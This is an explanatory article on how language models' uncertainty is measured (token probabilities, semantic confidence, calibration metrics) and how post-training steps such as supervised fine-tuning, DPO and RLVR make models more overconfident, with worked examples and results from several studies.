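# Where uncertainty gets lost between a language model's internal state and its final answer

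## What a model's uncertainty is and how it is measured

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The probabilities at each step show how close the alternatives were, but little of this information reaches the user. Someone who asks for the year of an event usually gets a sentence with one year in it, and that sentence looks the same whether the second most likely year had a probability of 0.4 or one in a million.

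There are two disputes in the research on this gap. The first is whether a model's stated confidence is a better or worse guide than confidence computed from its probabilities. The second is whether the training that turns a raw network into an assistant removes expressions of doubt because human raters dislike them. Both disputes are unclear until "confidence" is defined, and it has at least five possible definitions.

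### How a model produces an answer

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At the end of its computation the network has one raw score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a toy case with four candidates to continue "So long and thanks for": *all* has a logit of 1.2, *the* 0.9, *your* 0.1 and *that* −0.5. A function called softmax raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

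p(token) = exp(logit of the token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

This gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These are the token probabilities.

A separate procedure then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here *all*. Random sampling draws according to the probabilities, so it picks *the* about one time in three. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is by dividing every logit by a constant before the softmax. Lower temperatures bring sampling closer to greedy decoding. The probability of *all* rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, and falls to 0.27 at 10. The chosen token is added to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text until it produces an end marker. The finished sentence contains only the chosen tokens, with no record that *the* had a probability of 0.33.

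Training sets the numbers inside the network that determine these scores. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token over billions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", an early model in Jurafsky and Martin's account produced text saying that the small dog crossed the road. All later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses to instructions. Preference training uses judgments of which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses them through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the judgments, while direct preference optimization (DPO) uses them directly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose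 answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

Training on preference pairs makes a model more likely to produce whatever raters favour, including a confident or hesitant tone. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the question is what malaria is. The preferred answer quotes a health agency, and the rejected one reads "I don't know what malaria is." In another pair, about whether ketchup is a smoothie, the preferred answer opens with "I don't really know" and then makes a false claim.

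Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the final answer. This changes what the probabilities of the answer's tokens mean. Once the reasoning ends with a particular year, that year may have a probability close to 1 in the final sentence, even if a second run would have produced a different year.

### Where one can read uncertainty

Before producing any probability, the network computes activations, which are lists of numbers, one list for each token position in each of several dozen layers. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that the activations at one position can draw on all earlier positions, and that the answer comes from the activations at the last position after the final layer. Activations aren't labeled, so to learn whether they contain certain information, such as whether a statement is true, researchers train a small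 classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information, but this doesn't show whether the network uses it.

Token probabilities are easier to interpret, but an answer usually has several tokens, so researchers combine their probabilities into one number, the sequence confidence. Multiplying them gives the probability of that exact string. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 has a product of 0.405. But the product shrinks with length. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12, although no single token was very doubtful. Many studies therefore take the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product for n tokens, which is 0.74 for the three-token answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) remark in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this correction has had practical success but little theoretical justification.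 It can also hide doubt about the one token the reader cares about, such as a year. A ten-token sentence with the year at 0.5 and the other nine tokens at 0.99 has a geometric mean of 0.92.

Neither formula separates doubt about the fact from doubt about the wording. In the three-token answer, the token with probability 0.5 might be a year, with another year almost as likely, or it might be the opening word, where "It" and "The" would work equally well. The product is 0.405 either way. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread (0 bits for a certainty, 1 bit for a fair coin). Counted as separate strings, the three answers have an entropy of 1.36 bits. Merging the two that mean Paris leaves two answers with probabilities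 of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.47 bits.

Researchers usually measure a model's uncertainty about the meaning of its answer by asking it the same question many times. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample repeatedly at temperature 1, have another language model reduce each response to a short answer, and define semantic confidence as the share of the most common one. Grouping answers by meaning can introduce errors. Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as the same if each implies the other, and their automatic classifier agreed with hand labels 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

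Take an invented example. A user asks when a certain bridge opened. Ten samples, with different phrasings merged, give 1912 six times, 1913 three times and 1911 once. The semantic confidence is 0.6, and the entropy is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.3 bits,

against 0 bits if all ten had agreed and 3.3 if all ten had differed. The chat window, though, runs the model once, and the user reads "It was 1912." Other users with the same question would read, just as flatly, "It was 1913."

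The figure of 0.6 depends on more than the model's uncertainty about the bridge. With only ten samples, its standard error is about 0.15. At a temperature near zero, the same network would answer 1912 all ten times, and the semantic confidence would be 1.0. The figure ignores how close the answers are to one another, even though "around 1912" fits all ten. It also doesn't show why the samples disagree. The question may have two defensible answers, for example if the first train crossed in 1912 and the official opening followed in 1913, or the training text may have held too little about the bridge. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the standard names, aleatoric uncertainty for ambiguity in the input and epistemic uncertainty for missing knowledge, and notes that the usual metrics treat both alike. *Uncertainty Quantification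 for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) observes that ambiguity calls for a clarifying question and missing knowledge calls for a search.

Researchers can also ask a model how sure it is. Its reply, a number or fixed phrase, is called stated confidence and tends to be high. The model writes "90%" token by token, like any other text, and nothing forces that figure to agree with the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 openly available models to rate their own answers from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks, and compared each rating with the probability of the chosen option. Across questions, the two were barely related, with an average correlation of 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. This is partly because the ratings are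 compressed. If a model answers 8 or 10 to nearly everything, its ratings can't reflect the differences between questions. The probabilities can be wrong too, so the paper does not treat them as the correct values for the ratings to match.

Hedges are words such as "possibly" or "I think" that weaken a claim. Models use them to express doubt in ordinary answers, without being asked to and without giving a number. An answer with no marker of certainty or doubt, like the one about the bridge, is a plain statement.

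The probability a model assigns to the tokens of an answer depends on the prompt that precedes it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer constant and changed only the text before it, using five open models and four sets of questions. The average sequence confidence (a geometric mean) was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Most of the shift in how token probabilities compared with stated confidence came from changes to the instruction, not from where the answer began. A sequence confidence is therefore nearly impossible to interpret if the prompt isn't reported with it.

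Which measures can be used also depends on access to the model. An ordinary user has only the text of one answer. Repeated sampling and stated confidence require only the model's text, though sampling multiplies the computation by the number of samples. Token probabilities require an interface that exposes them, and probes require access to the network's internals.

### Calibration and ranking

Checking which of these numbers to trust requires comparing them with the model's accuracy on many questions with known answers. A confidence measure is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Nakkiran and colleagues tested semantic confidence this way and found that base models are often calibrated. A single answer cannot show this, since a confidence of 0.6 that the bridge opened in 1912 may have been appropriate even if it opened in 1913.

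Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 0.9 confidence and five with 0.6 confidence. Four of the answers at 0.9 are right, and two of those at 0.6 are right. Three metrics are in common use.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The gaps here are 0.1 and 0.2, and the ECE is 0.15. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the score here is 0.225. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence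 in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for chance.

| Confidence given to the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Rescaled to 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4 makes the confidence perfectly calibrated on these questions but doesn't change the AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. The bottom row shows the case Lin and colleagues warn about, a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy. It is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives no hint as to which answers to check. The constant has a better ECE than the model's original confidence but a worse Brier score, because the Brier score adds a penalty for miscalibration and subtracts a credit for separating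 likely from unlikely answers. The constant has neither and scores 0.24. The original confidence has a penalty of 0.025 and a credit of 0.04, so it scores 0.225, where lower is better.

Confidences can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.99 and 0.98 and two wrong ones have 0.97 and 0.96. The AUROC is a perfect 1.0, so a program that keeps the half with the highest confidence makes no mistakes. Yet average confidence is 0.975 and accuracy is 0.5, which gives an ECE of 0.475 with all four answers in one group, and a reader who sees "97%" beside a wrong answer is badly misled. Rescaling can correct this by fitting an increasing function on questions with known answers and applying it to new ones. It works to the extent that the new questions resemble the old. Rescaling cannot fix a poor ranking, because an increasing function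 keeps the answers in the same order. A change of prompt can reorder them. When Kim and Kang changed the text before the answers, the AUROC of the sequence confidence rose from 0.568 to 0.757.

ECE also has a weakness: its value depends on how the groups are drawn, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which of two methods looks better. A more basic problem is that developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none included calibration. The report on the older GPT-4 did.

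### Four kinds of loss

Between the network and the reader, uncertainty can go missing in four ways, and they call for different repairs.

Further training can distort this signal. Suppose it makes the bridge answer appear in all ten of ten samples instead of six, but the model gets questions of this kind right no more often than before. Every later step then relies on an inaccurate number. Testing the model on questions with known answers reveals the error, and rescaling corrects it if the answers are still ranked in the same order by confidence. If every answer now has a confidence of 1.0, that ranking is lost and rescaling can't recover it.

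A model's activations can also contain information that its answer doesn't use. Laubrock compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. Probes for whether a statement was true, with or without negation, scored at or near ceiling in every model. Several base models didn't use this information in their answers, and post-training fixed this. When the task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the probes again did well and the answers poorly, but post-training made the answers worse on average. The same broad kind of training can therefore help or hinder a model's use of the information in its activations. These tasks tested judgments about a text in the prompt, not reports of confidence, but an answer could fail to reflect information about confidence in the same way, and rescaling the answer would not recover it.

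Sometimes uncertainty appears in a model's earlier text but is missing from the final version. A model may weigh 1912 against 1913 in its chain of thought but mention only 1912 in its final answer, or "probably 1912" in a draft may become "1912" in the summary. This can happen even when none of the model's probabilities are wrong. Comparing the two texts reveals the loss, and anyone who still has the earlier text can restore the uncertainty.

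Last, a reader can misunderstand the uncertainty that an answer expresses. The effect of "It was probably 1912" depends on what the reader takes "probably" to mean. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed native speakers of seven languages answers worded with varying certainty, and asked for the lowest and highest confidence that each wording conveyed. For the English wordings, the gap between the two averaged 0.23. Japanese annotators gave lower values to the most confident wordings than speakers of the other languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the most doubtful. These differences between languages are based on only seven to ten annotators per language. But the ranges were wide in all seven languages, so readers understand a hedge chosen to convey 0.6 as a broad range of confidence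 around that value.

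## Base models whose answer frequencies match their accuracy

Post-training can damage a base model's calibration only if the model was well calibrated to begin with, so it matters how closely its probabilities match its accuracy. An early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found all three clearly miscalibrated.

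### Measurements on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. They listed lettered answer options in the prompt, so that a whole answer was one token, and measured the probability the model assigned to each letter. For the largest models, these probabilities agreed well with accuracy on a wide range of tests. Calibration improved with model size and with the number of solved examples in the prompt. It also depended on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

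For questions without answer options, Kadavath and colleagues had a model write an answer, then asked it in a new prompt whether that answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "true", called P(True), was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5 when the prompt had no examples, but reasonably calibrated with twenty. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task.

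A short experiment in the same paper tested models after RLHF. Their probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, this lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.71. A single correction could work on all three tests only because RLHF had mostly exaggerated the probabilities without scrambling them. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

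OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known measurement of this kind. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-4's letter probabilities was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. OpenAI found the two versions equally accurate on average on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams, which suggests that post-training changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

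OpenAI published almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4, so outsiders could not look for the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison on six open models and found the same pattern in all six.

| Model | ECE on MMLU, base | ECE on MMLU, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (part of the test) | 0.007 | 0.074 |
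| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 |

In normal use, a post-trained model receives its text in a chat template, which marks what the user wrote and what the model wrote. To separate the template's effect from that of post-training, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also gave the post-trained models the plain prompt they had used for the base models. Post-training alone worsened calibration, raising the ECE by 0.131 on average, and the template added another 0.027. Post-training also raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points.

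The accuracy of answers given the same probability also varies greatly between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

### Counting meanings instead of letters

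People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues did not expect the same calibration without visible options, because different wordings would split the probability of one answer. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple avoided this problem by measuring semantic confidence, the share of samples that agree on the most common answer.

They drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, using a prompt with five solved examples. When the responses were full sentences, a second model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, extracted the core answer from each one. Simple text rules did this for the other formats. On factual questions, the second model also judged whether two short answers agreed, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" counted as one. They counted the model as correct on a question if its most common answer matched the reference answer.

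Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on four datasets. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level mathematics problems. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains factual questions selected to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. The prompts asked for a single word or phrase, a complete sentence or, on the mathematical sets only, a chain of thought followed by an answer. The experiments covered more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. Calibration error was measured with a smoothed version of ECE, which averages over neighbouring confidence levels instead of sorting answers into fixed groups.

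### Why pretraining should produce calibration

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the text that actually came next. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that minimizing this loss also produces calibration, even though calibration is not an explicit goal.

Suppose that on a large group of questions a base model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7, but this answer is right only 60% of the time. Now change the top answer's probability to p and let the other answers share the rest in the same proportions as before. The part of the average loss that depends on p is

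−(0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)).

The loss is 0.696 at p = 0.7, 0.673 at p = 0.6 and 0.693 at p = 0.5. Its minimum is at p = 0.6, which equals the accuracy. The model could therefore lower its loss with a simple rule. Whenever the top answer has a probability of 0.7, the model would multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64, then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1.

The paper proves the link between such rules and calibration for adjustments that depend only on the confidence level and treat all wordings of the top answer alike. For any model, any way of grouping answers and any distribution of questions, semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment would lower the average loss. A more general version shows that a model is close to calibrated when these adjustments can lower the loss only slightly, and vice versa. In the example, correcting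 the gap of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.023. Correcting a gap of 0.05 would lower it by only 0.005, so the last few points of miscalibration add very little to a model's loss.

The theorem doesn't show that training actually finds these savings. That requires two more steps, which are conjectures with partial proofs.

One reason to expect base models' answer frequencies to match their accuracy is the assumption that if a network could easily learn an adjustment that lowers its loss, it has already learned it during pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues take this assumption from earlier theoretical work, which proved a related result: if a small network can represent a set of adjustments, none of them would improve the best network of a slightly larger size. Another reason is that developers of language models watch the loss on text held out from training and stop before it starts to rise. Developers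 of image classifiers often train past that point because the share of correct labels still improves, and some of those classifiers are severely overconfident.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured calibration during pretraining using Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training. On next-token prediction, a Pythia model's calibration error dropped very early and then stayed low while its accuracy kept rising. Pythia models of every size, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 on this task. Models therefore seem to learn single-token calibration easily, though this doesn't establish the same for whole answers.

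We still need to know which adjustments are easy to learn when a network writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as the final answer, the network has to change the probability of the response's first word, which may be "Paris", "Rome" or merely "The". For each possible next token, let g be the probability that the response will give the top answer if that token is added. The rule from the example multiplies each token's probability by 1 − 0.36g and then rescales. "Paris" has a g of 1, so its probability is multiplied by 0.64. "Rome" has a g of 0, so its probability is unchanged before rescaling. If "The" leads to Paris 70% of the time, its factor is about 0.75. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a formula this simple is always enough if the network has the values of g. They do not prove that a network has these values or that training would find the formula.

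This requires the model to predict its own answers, which it can do without knowing the correct one. For example, a model that gives the wrong capital in 40% of its responses meets the condition if it can predict that it will give that answer 40% of the time. Under the theory, a base model should therefore be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone.

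The researchers tested this condition on GSM8K, with five Qwen2.5 base models and all three response styles. They used LoRA to train a small set of added parameters in each model to produce the short answer that the original model would have reached. Where this worked well, the original model was also well calibrated. The failures were the chain-of-thought settings and the smallest model answering in full sentences. A developer could use this test to predict calibration without an answer key. But the evidence is limited to 15 combinations of model and response style, from one model family and one dataset. Since nearly all the failures involved reasoning, the correlation doesn't rule out that reasoning harms calibration in some other way.

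### Base models that answer directly

Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. On the competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had a calibration error of 0.017 with short answers and 0.031 with full sentences. The theory predicts this similarity, because a model can represent how often it will answer "Paris" before its wording is determined.

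Model size made no clear difference to calibration. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration error was unrelated to accuracy across base models. Kadavath and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of single tokens, mostly in multiple-choice tests. A small model can be well calibrated and still know very little. Its 50 responses to a hard question scatter over many answers, so the most common answer's share is as low as the model's accuracy.

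Even a small base model, when it answers directly, has roughly correct information about how far to trust its answer. This is relevant to what happens to that information later, between the network and the reader.

### What post-training changes

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. On the competition problems, the post-trained version of the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had calibration errors between 0.126 and 0.947, depending on the response style. At 0.947, its sampled answers were nearly unanimous and nearly always wrong. This result may partly reflect an awkward format, since Qwen models often began to reason when the prompt asked for only the answer, and the researchers discarded those responses.

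The theory gives no reason to expect calibration once training stops minimizing cross-entropy, though it doesn't predict that every post-trained model will be miscalibrated. Rewarding right answers can make a model overconfident. In the invented bridge example, suppose that what a model has learned supports 1912 with a probability of 0.6, 1913 with 0.3 and 1911 with 0.1. If its responses follow these proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. If it always answers 1912, it is right 60% of the time. Training that rewards right answers therefore favours giving 1912 in every response, which raises the semantic confidence to 1.0 while accuracy is still 0.6. This can happen even if raters don't dislike hedging. Preferences about tone may add to the loss of calibration, but overconfidence in the answer frequencies isn't evidence of them.

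Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to separate the effects of different types of training. One was the base model, one had supervised fine-tuning, and one had supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. The other two were better calibrated, as the theory suggests, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. This comparison covers only one model lineage.

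Zhu and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. In their experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, supervised fine-tuning on instructions made calibration worse, especially when an AI had written the training examples, and RLHF then left it about the same. They measured token probabilities instead of answer frequencies, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Both results are also compatible with the theory, which predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of AI-written instructions might lower the loss on those instructions and still worsen calibration on facts and exam questions. Even so, training with cross-entropy alone doesn't guarantee that supervised fine-tuning will preserve calibration.

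### Reasoning before the answer

With a chain of thought, base models lost their calibration on both mathematical datasets. The calibration error of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the competition problems rose from 0.017 to 0.203. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics itself was not the cause. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the loss to the model's inability to predict the result of a long calculation from the question alone, since the result depends on the extra computation that makes reasoning useful.

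Base models tended to be underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead. For example, if 30 of 50 chains of thought end in the correct number and the other 20 contain various errors, the confidence is 0.6. If the most common answer is right on every such question, the accuracy is 1.0.

The figure of 0.6 is too low for a system that takes a majority vote over 50 responses. It is correct for a chat user, who gets only one response, because in this example a single response is right 60% of the time. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the competition problems, so reasoning does not affect confidence in a consistent way. A later section examines this in a forecasting model.

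### What calibration on a dataset leaves open

Calibration is an average over many questions, so a confidence of 0.7 doesn't settle whether any single answer is right. Suppose that half of the questions with a confidence of 0.7 are about bridges and half are about films, and that the model is right on 90% of the bridge questions and 50% of the film questions. The confidence is calibrated for the whole set but too low for bridges and too high for films. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should also remove such gaps where the model can easily tell the groups apart, and they found calibration on each of their four datasets separately. Differences that the model can't detect would remain.

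The result also covers only the most common answer. In the bridge example, it applies to the 0.6 for 1912 but not the 0.3 for 1913. Having every answer's share calibrated at once is a much stronger property, and the paper explains why we shouldn't expect pretraining to produce it.

The mechanism should fail on some questions. The researchers would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, for example, because this dataset of questions about common misconceptions is unlike most of the pretraining data. Kadavath and colleagues had found that large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA, but their prompts included the answer options. Picking the correct answer when it is listed next to the popular mistake is easier than coming up with it.

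Semantic confidence also takes a lot of computation. Measuring it for 10,000 questions requires generating 500,000 responses, then using a second model to shorten and compare many of them. A chat service that showed the figure beside each reply would have to generate 50 replies to display one. It would also be sampling from a post-trained model, whose answer frequencies often no longer match its accuracy.

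## One model measured after each step of training

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant shows how much calibration changed, but not which training step changed it. Identifying the step requires saved copies of the model from every stage, which few developers publish. The Allen Institute for AI published them for Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe it applied to Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B. The model went through supervised fine-tuning on about 940,000 examples, then preference training with DPO, then RLVR.

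Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked all four versions the same 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, a dataset generated from Wikidata entries, many of them obscure, and the rest came from TriviaQA. Each version gave one short answer per question by greedy decoding, and they computed its sequence confidence as a geometric mean. They then counted the wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more, which a filter that removes low-confidence answers would let through.

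| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong answers at 0.95 or above | Right answers at 0.95 or above (about) | Share of these answers that were wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 1,450 | 4.2% | 3.625 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 2,950 | 8.0% | 2.818 |
| After DPO | 621 | 4,740 | 11.6% | 2.150 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 5,480 | 13.5% | 1.936 |

Training increased confident errors more than thirteenfold and confident right answers nearly fourfold, so the share of errors among confident answers is a fairer measure than the number of errors. If a program accepted every answer with confidence above 0.95, one in 24 accepted answers would be wrong with the base model and one in 7 with the final version. The program would also accept about four times as many answers with the final version.

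A sequence confidence of 0.95 can make an answer look more probable than it is. A three-token answer with a score of at least 0.95 has a probability of at least 0.86 as a whole. The final version was right on 86.5% of its answers in this band, at the bottom of the range that the probabilities would justify.

All three training steps increased the number of confident errors. Supervised fine-tuning quadrupled it, and DPO added the most errors. Zhu and colleagues had also found that supervised fine-tuning harmed calibration, while in the one model lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues examined step by step, calibration worsened mainly because of DPO.

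The entropies in the last column use natural logarithms. A value of 3.625 corresponds to an even choice among about 38 tokens, and 1.936 to an even choice among about 7. The average gap between the two highest logits grew from 1.256 to 2.024 over the same stages. A gap of 1.256 makes the top token 3.5 times as likely as the second, and a gap of 2.024 makes it 7.6 times as likely.

This stage-by-stage comparison is the firmest evidence in the paper, because all four versions were measured with the same procedure. Other tables contradict each other. For Mistral-7B, one table shows accuracy falling from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training, while another shows it rising on both datasets. The Llama-3.1-8B base model makes 63 confident errors in the comparison of stages, 38 in the main results and 23 in a breakdown by dataset. Confident errors increase after post-training in every table, but the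 paper's headline range, a tenfold to 35-fold increase across five model families, deserves little weight.

The errors seem to be real. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors from the five families and confirmed that 493 were false answers, such as that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*. The other seven were borderline cases, such as a nickname missing from the answer key.

### Answer length and chat format

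Post-trained models tend to write longer answers, and length alone can change the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In a second set of checkpoints, based on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The initial drop came from longer answers, not greater caution. The fine-tuned version had started to answer in sentences of about eleven tokens, and words like "The" and "official", with probabilities of 0.70 to 0.85, pulled the mean below the 0.95 threshold however high a probability the model gave the name. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the fine-tuned version had more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

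The Tülu 3 versions avoid most of this problem because their answers averaged between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens at every stage, but a small bias remains. The doubt about a name usually falls on its first token, and the later tokens are nearly certain. The geometric mean of the token probabilities in an n-token answer is then roughly the n-th root of the first token's probability. At the base model's average of 2.6 tokens for wrong answers, a geometric mean of 0.95 requires a first-token probability of about 0.88, while at the final version's average of 3.2 tokens it requires only 0.85. First-token entropy doesn't depend on length, and it fell at every stage. But it includes doubt about wording, so part of the fall may mean only that the model learned to start with the name.

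The chat template is another possible cause. Huang and colleagues tested this on three other pairs of models by giving the post-trained model in each pair every question both with and without its chat template.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Post-trained, bare text | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

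They conclude that the changed weights account for most of the increase, but the counts don't support this for every model. Removing the template eliminated about half of the added errors for Mistral-7B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. For Llama-3-8B, the changed weights multiplied the errors by six, and adding the template multiplied them by nearly six again. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had found a much smaller effect of the template on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter.

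So training changes the model's confidence even without a chat format, but the format can matter as much. The format is less likely to explain the later Tülu 3 stages. The three post-trained versions went through the same procedure, so introducing a template can't explain the rise from 258 errors to 852.

### Why DPO keeps widening the gap

Call the preferred answer in a DPO training pair w and the rejected one l. Let π(w) and π(l) be the probabilities that the model in training gives to the two answers, and π₀(w) and π₀(l) the probabilities from a frozen copy made before DPO. The change in the odds is

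m = ln(π(w)/π(l)) − ln(π₀(w)/π₀(l)),

and the loss for the pair is

−ln σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The constant β is often 0.1. With that value, the loss falls from 0.69 at the start, where m is 0, to 0.31 at m = 10 and 0.007 at m = 50, but it never reaches zero. Its slope, −βσ(−βm), is negative for every finite m, so moving the two answers further apart always lowers the loss a little more.

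In the bridge example, suppose the frozen copy gives "1912" a probability of 0.6 and "1913" a probability of 0.3, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of 1912. If the preferred answer is 1912 and training reaches m = 3, those odds become 40 to 1. If the preferred answer is 1913, the odds in favor of 1913 start at 1 to 2 and become 10 to 1 at the same m. The loss contains no term for how much the model has learned about the bridge.

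The pretraining loss, by contrast, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. The DPO loss has a similar minimum only if the data contain conflicting judgments of the same pair. If 60% of raters preferred 1912, the loss would be lowest where σ(βm) = 0.6, which is at m ≈ 4 for a β of 0.1. Even at that minimum, the odds for 1912 would be about 115 to 1. With only one judgment per pair, the loss keeps falling as the odds rise. DPO can therefore raise a model's confidence even if raters don't dislike hedges.

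Huang and colleagues prove that the pressure on m never ends, and infer that it drives confidence in factual errors towards certainty. The proof applies to the pairs in the training data, and their experiments had mixed results on whether the effect spreads to other questions. They trained a post-trained Mistral-7B on 3,000 preference pairs for ten passes. Between the first pass and the tenth, the average gap between the top two logits grew from 3.61 to 4.51 and the ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The number of confident errors barely changed in the first pass, from 1,615 to 1,630, then rose to 2,409 after eight passes before falling to 2,137. On Qwen3-8B, DPO produced no runaway growth in the gap.

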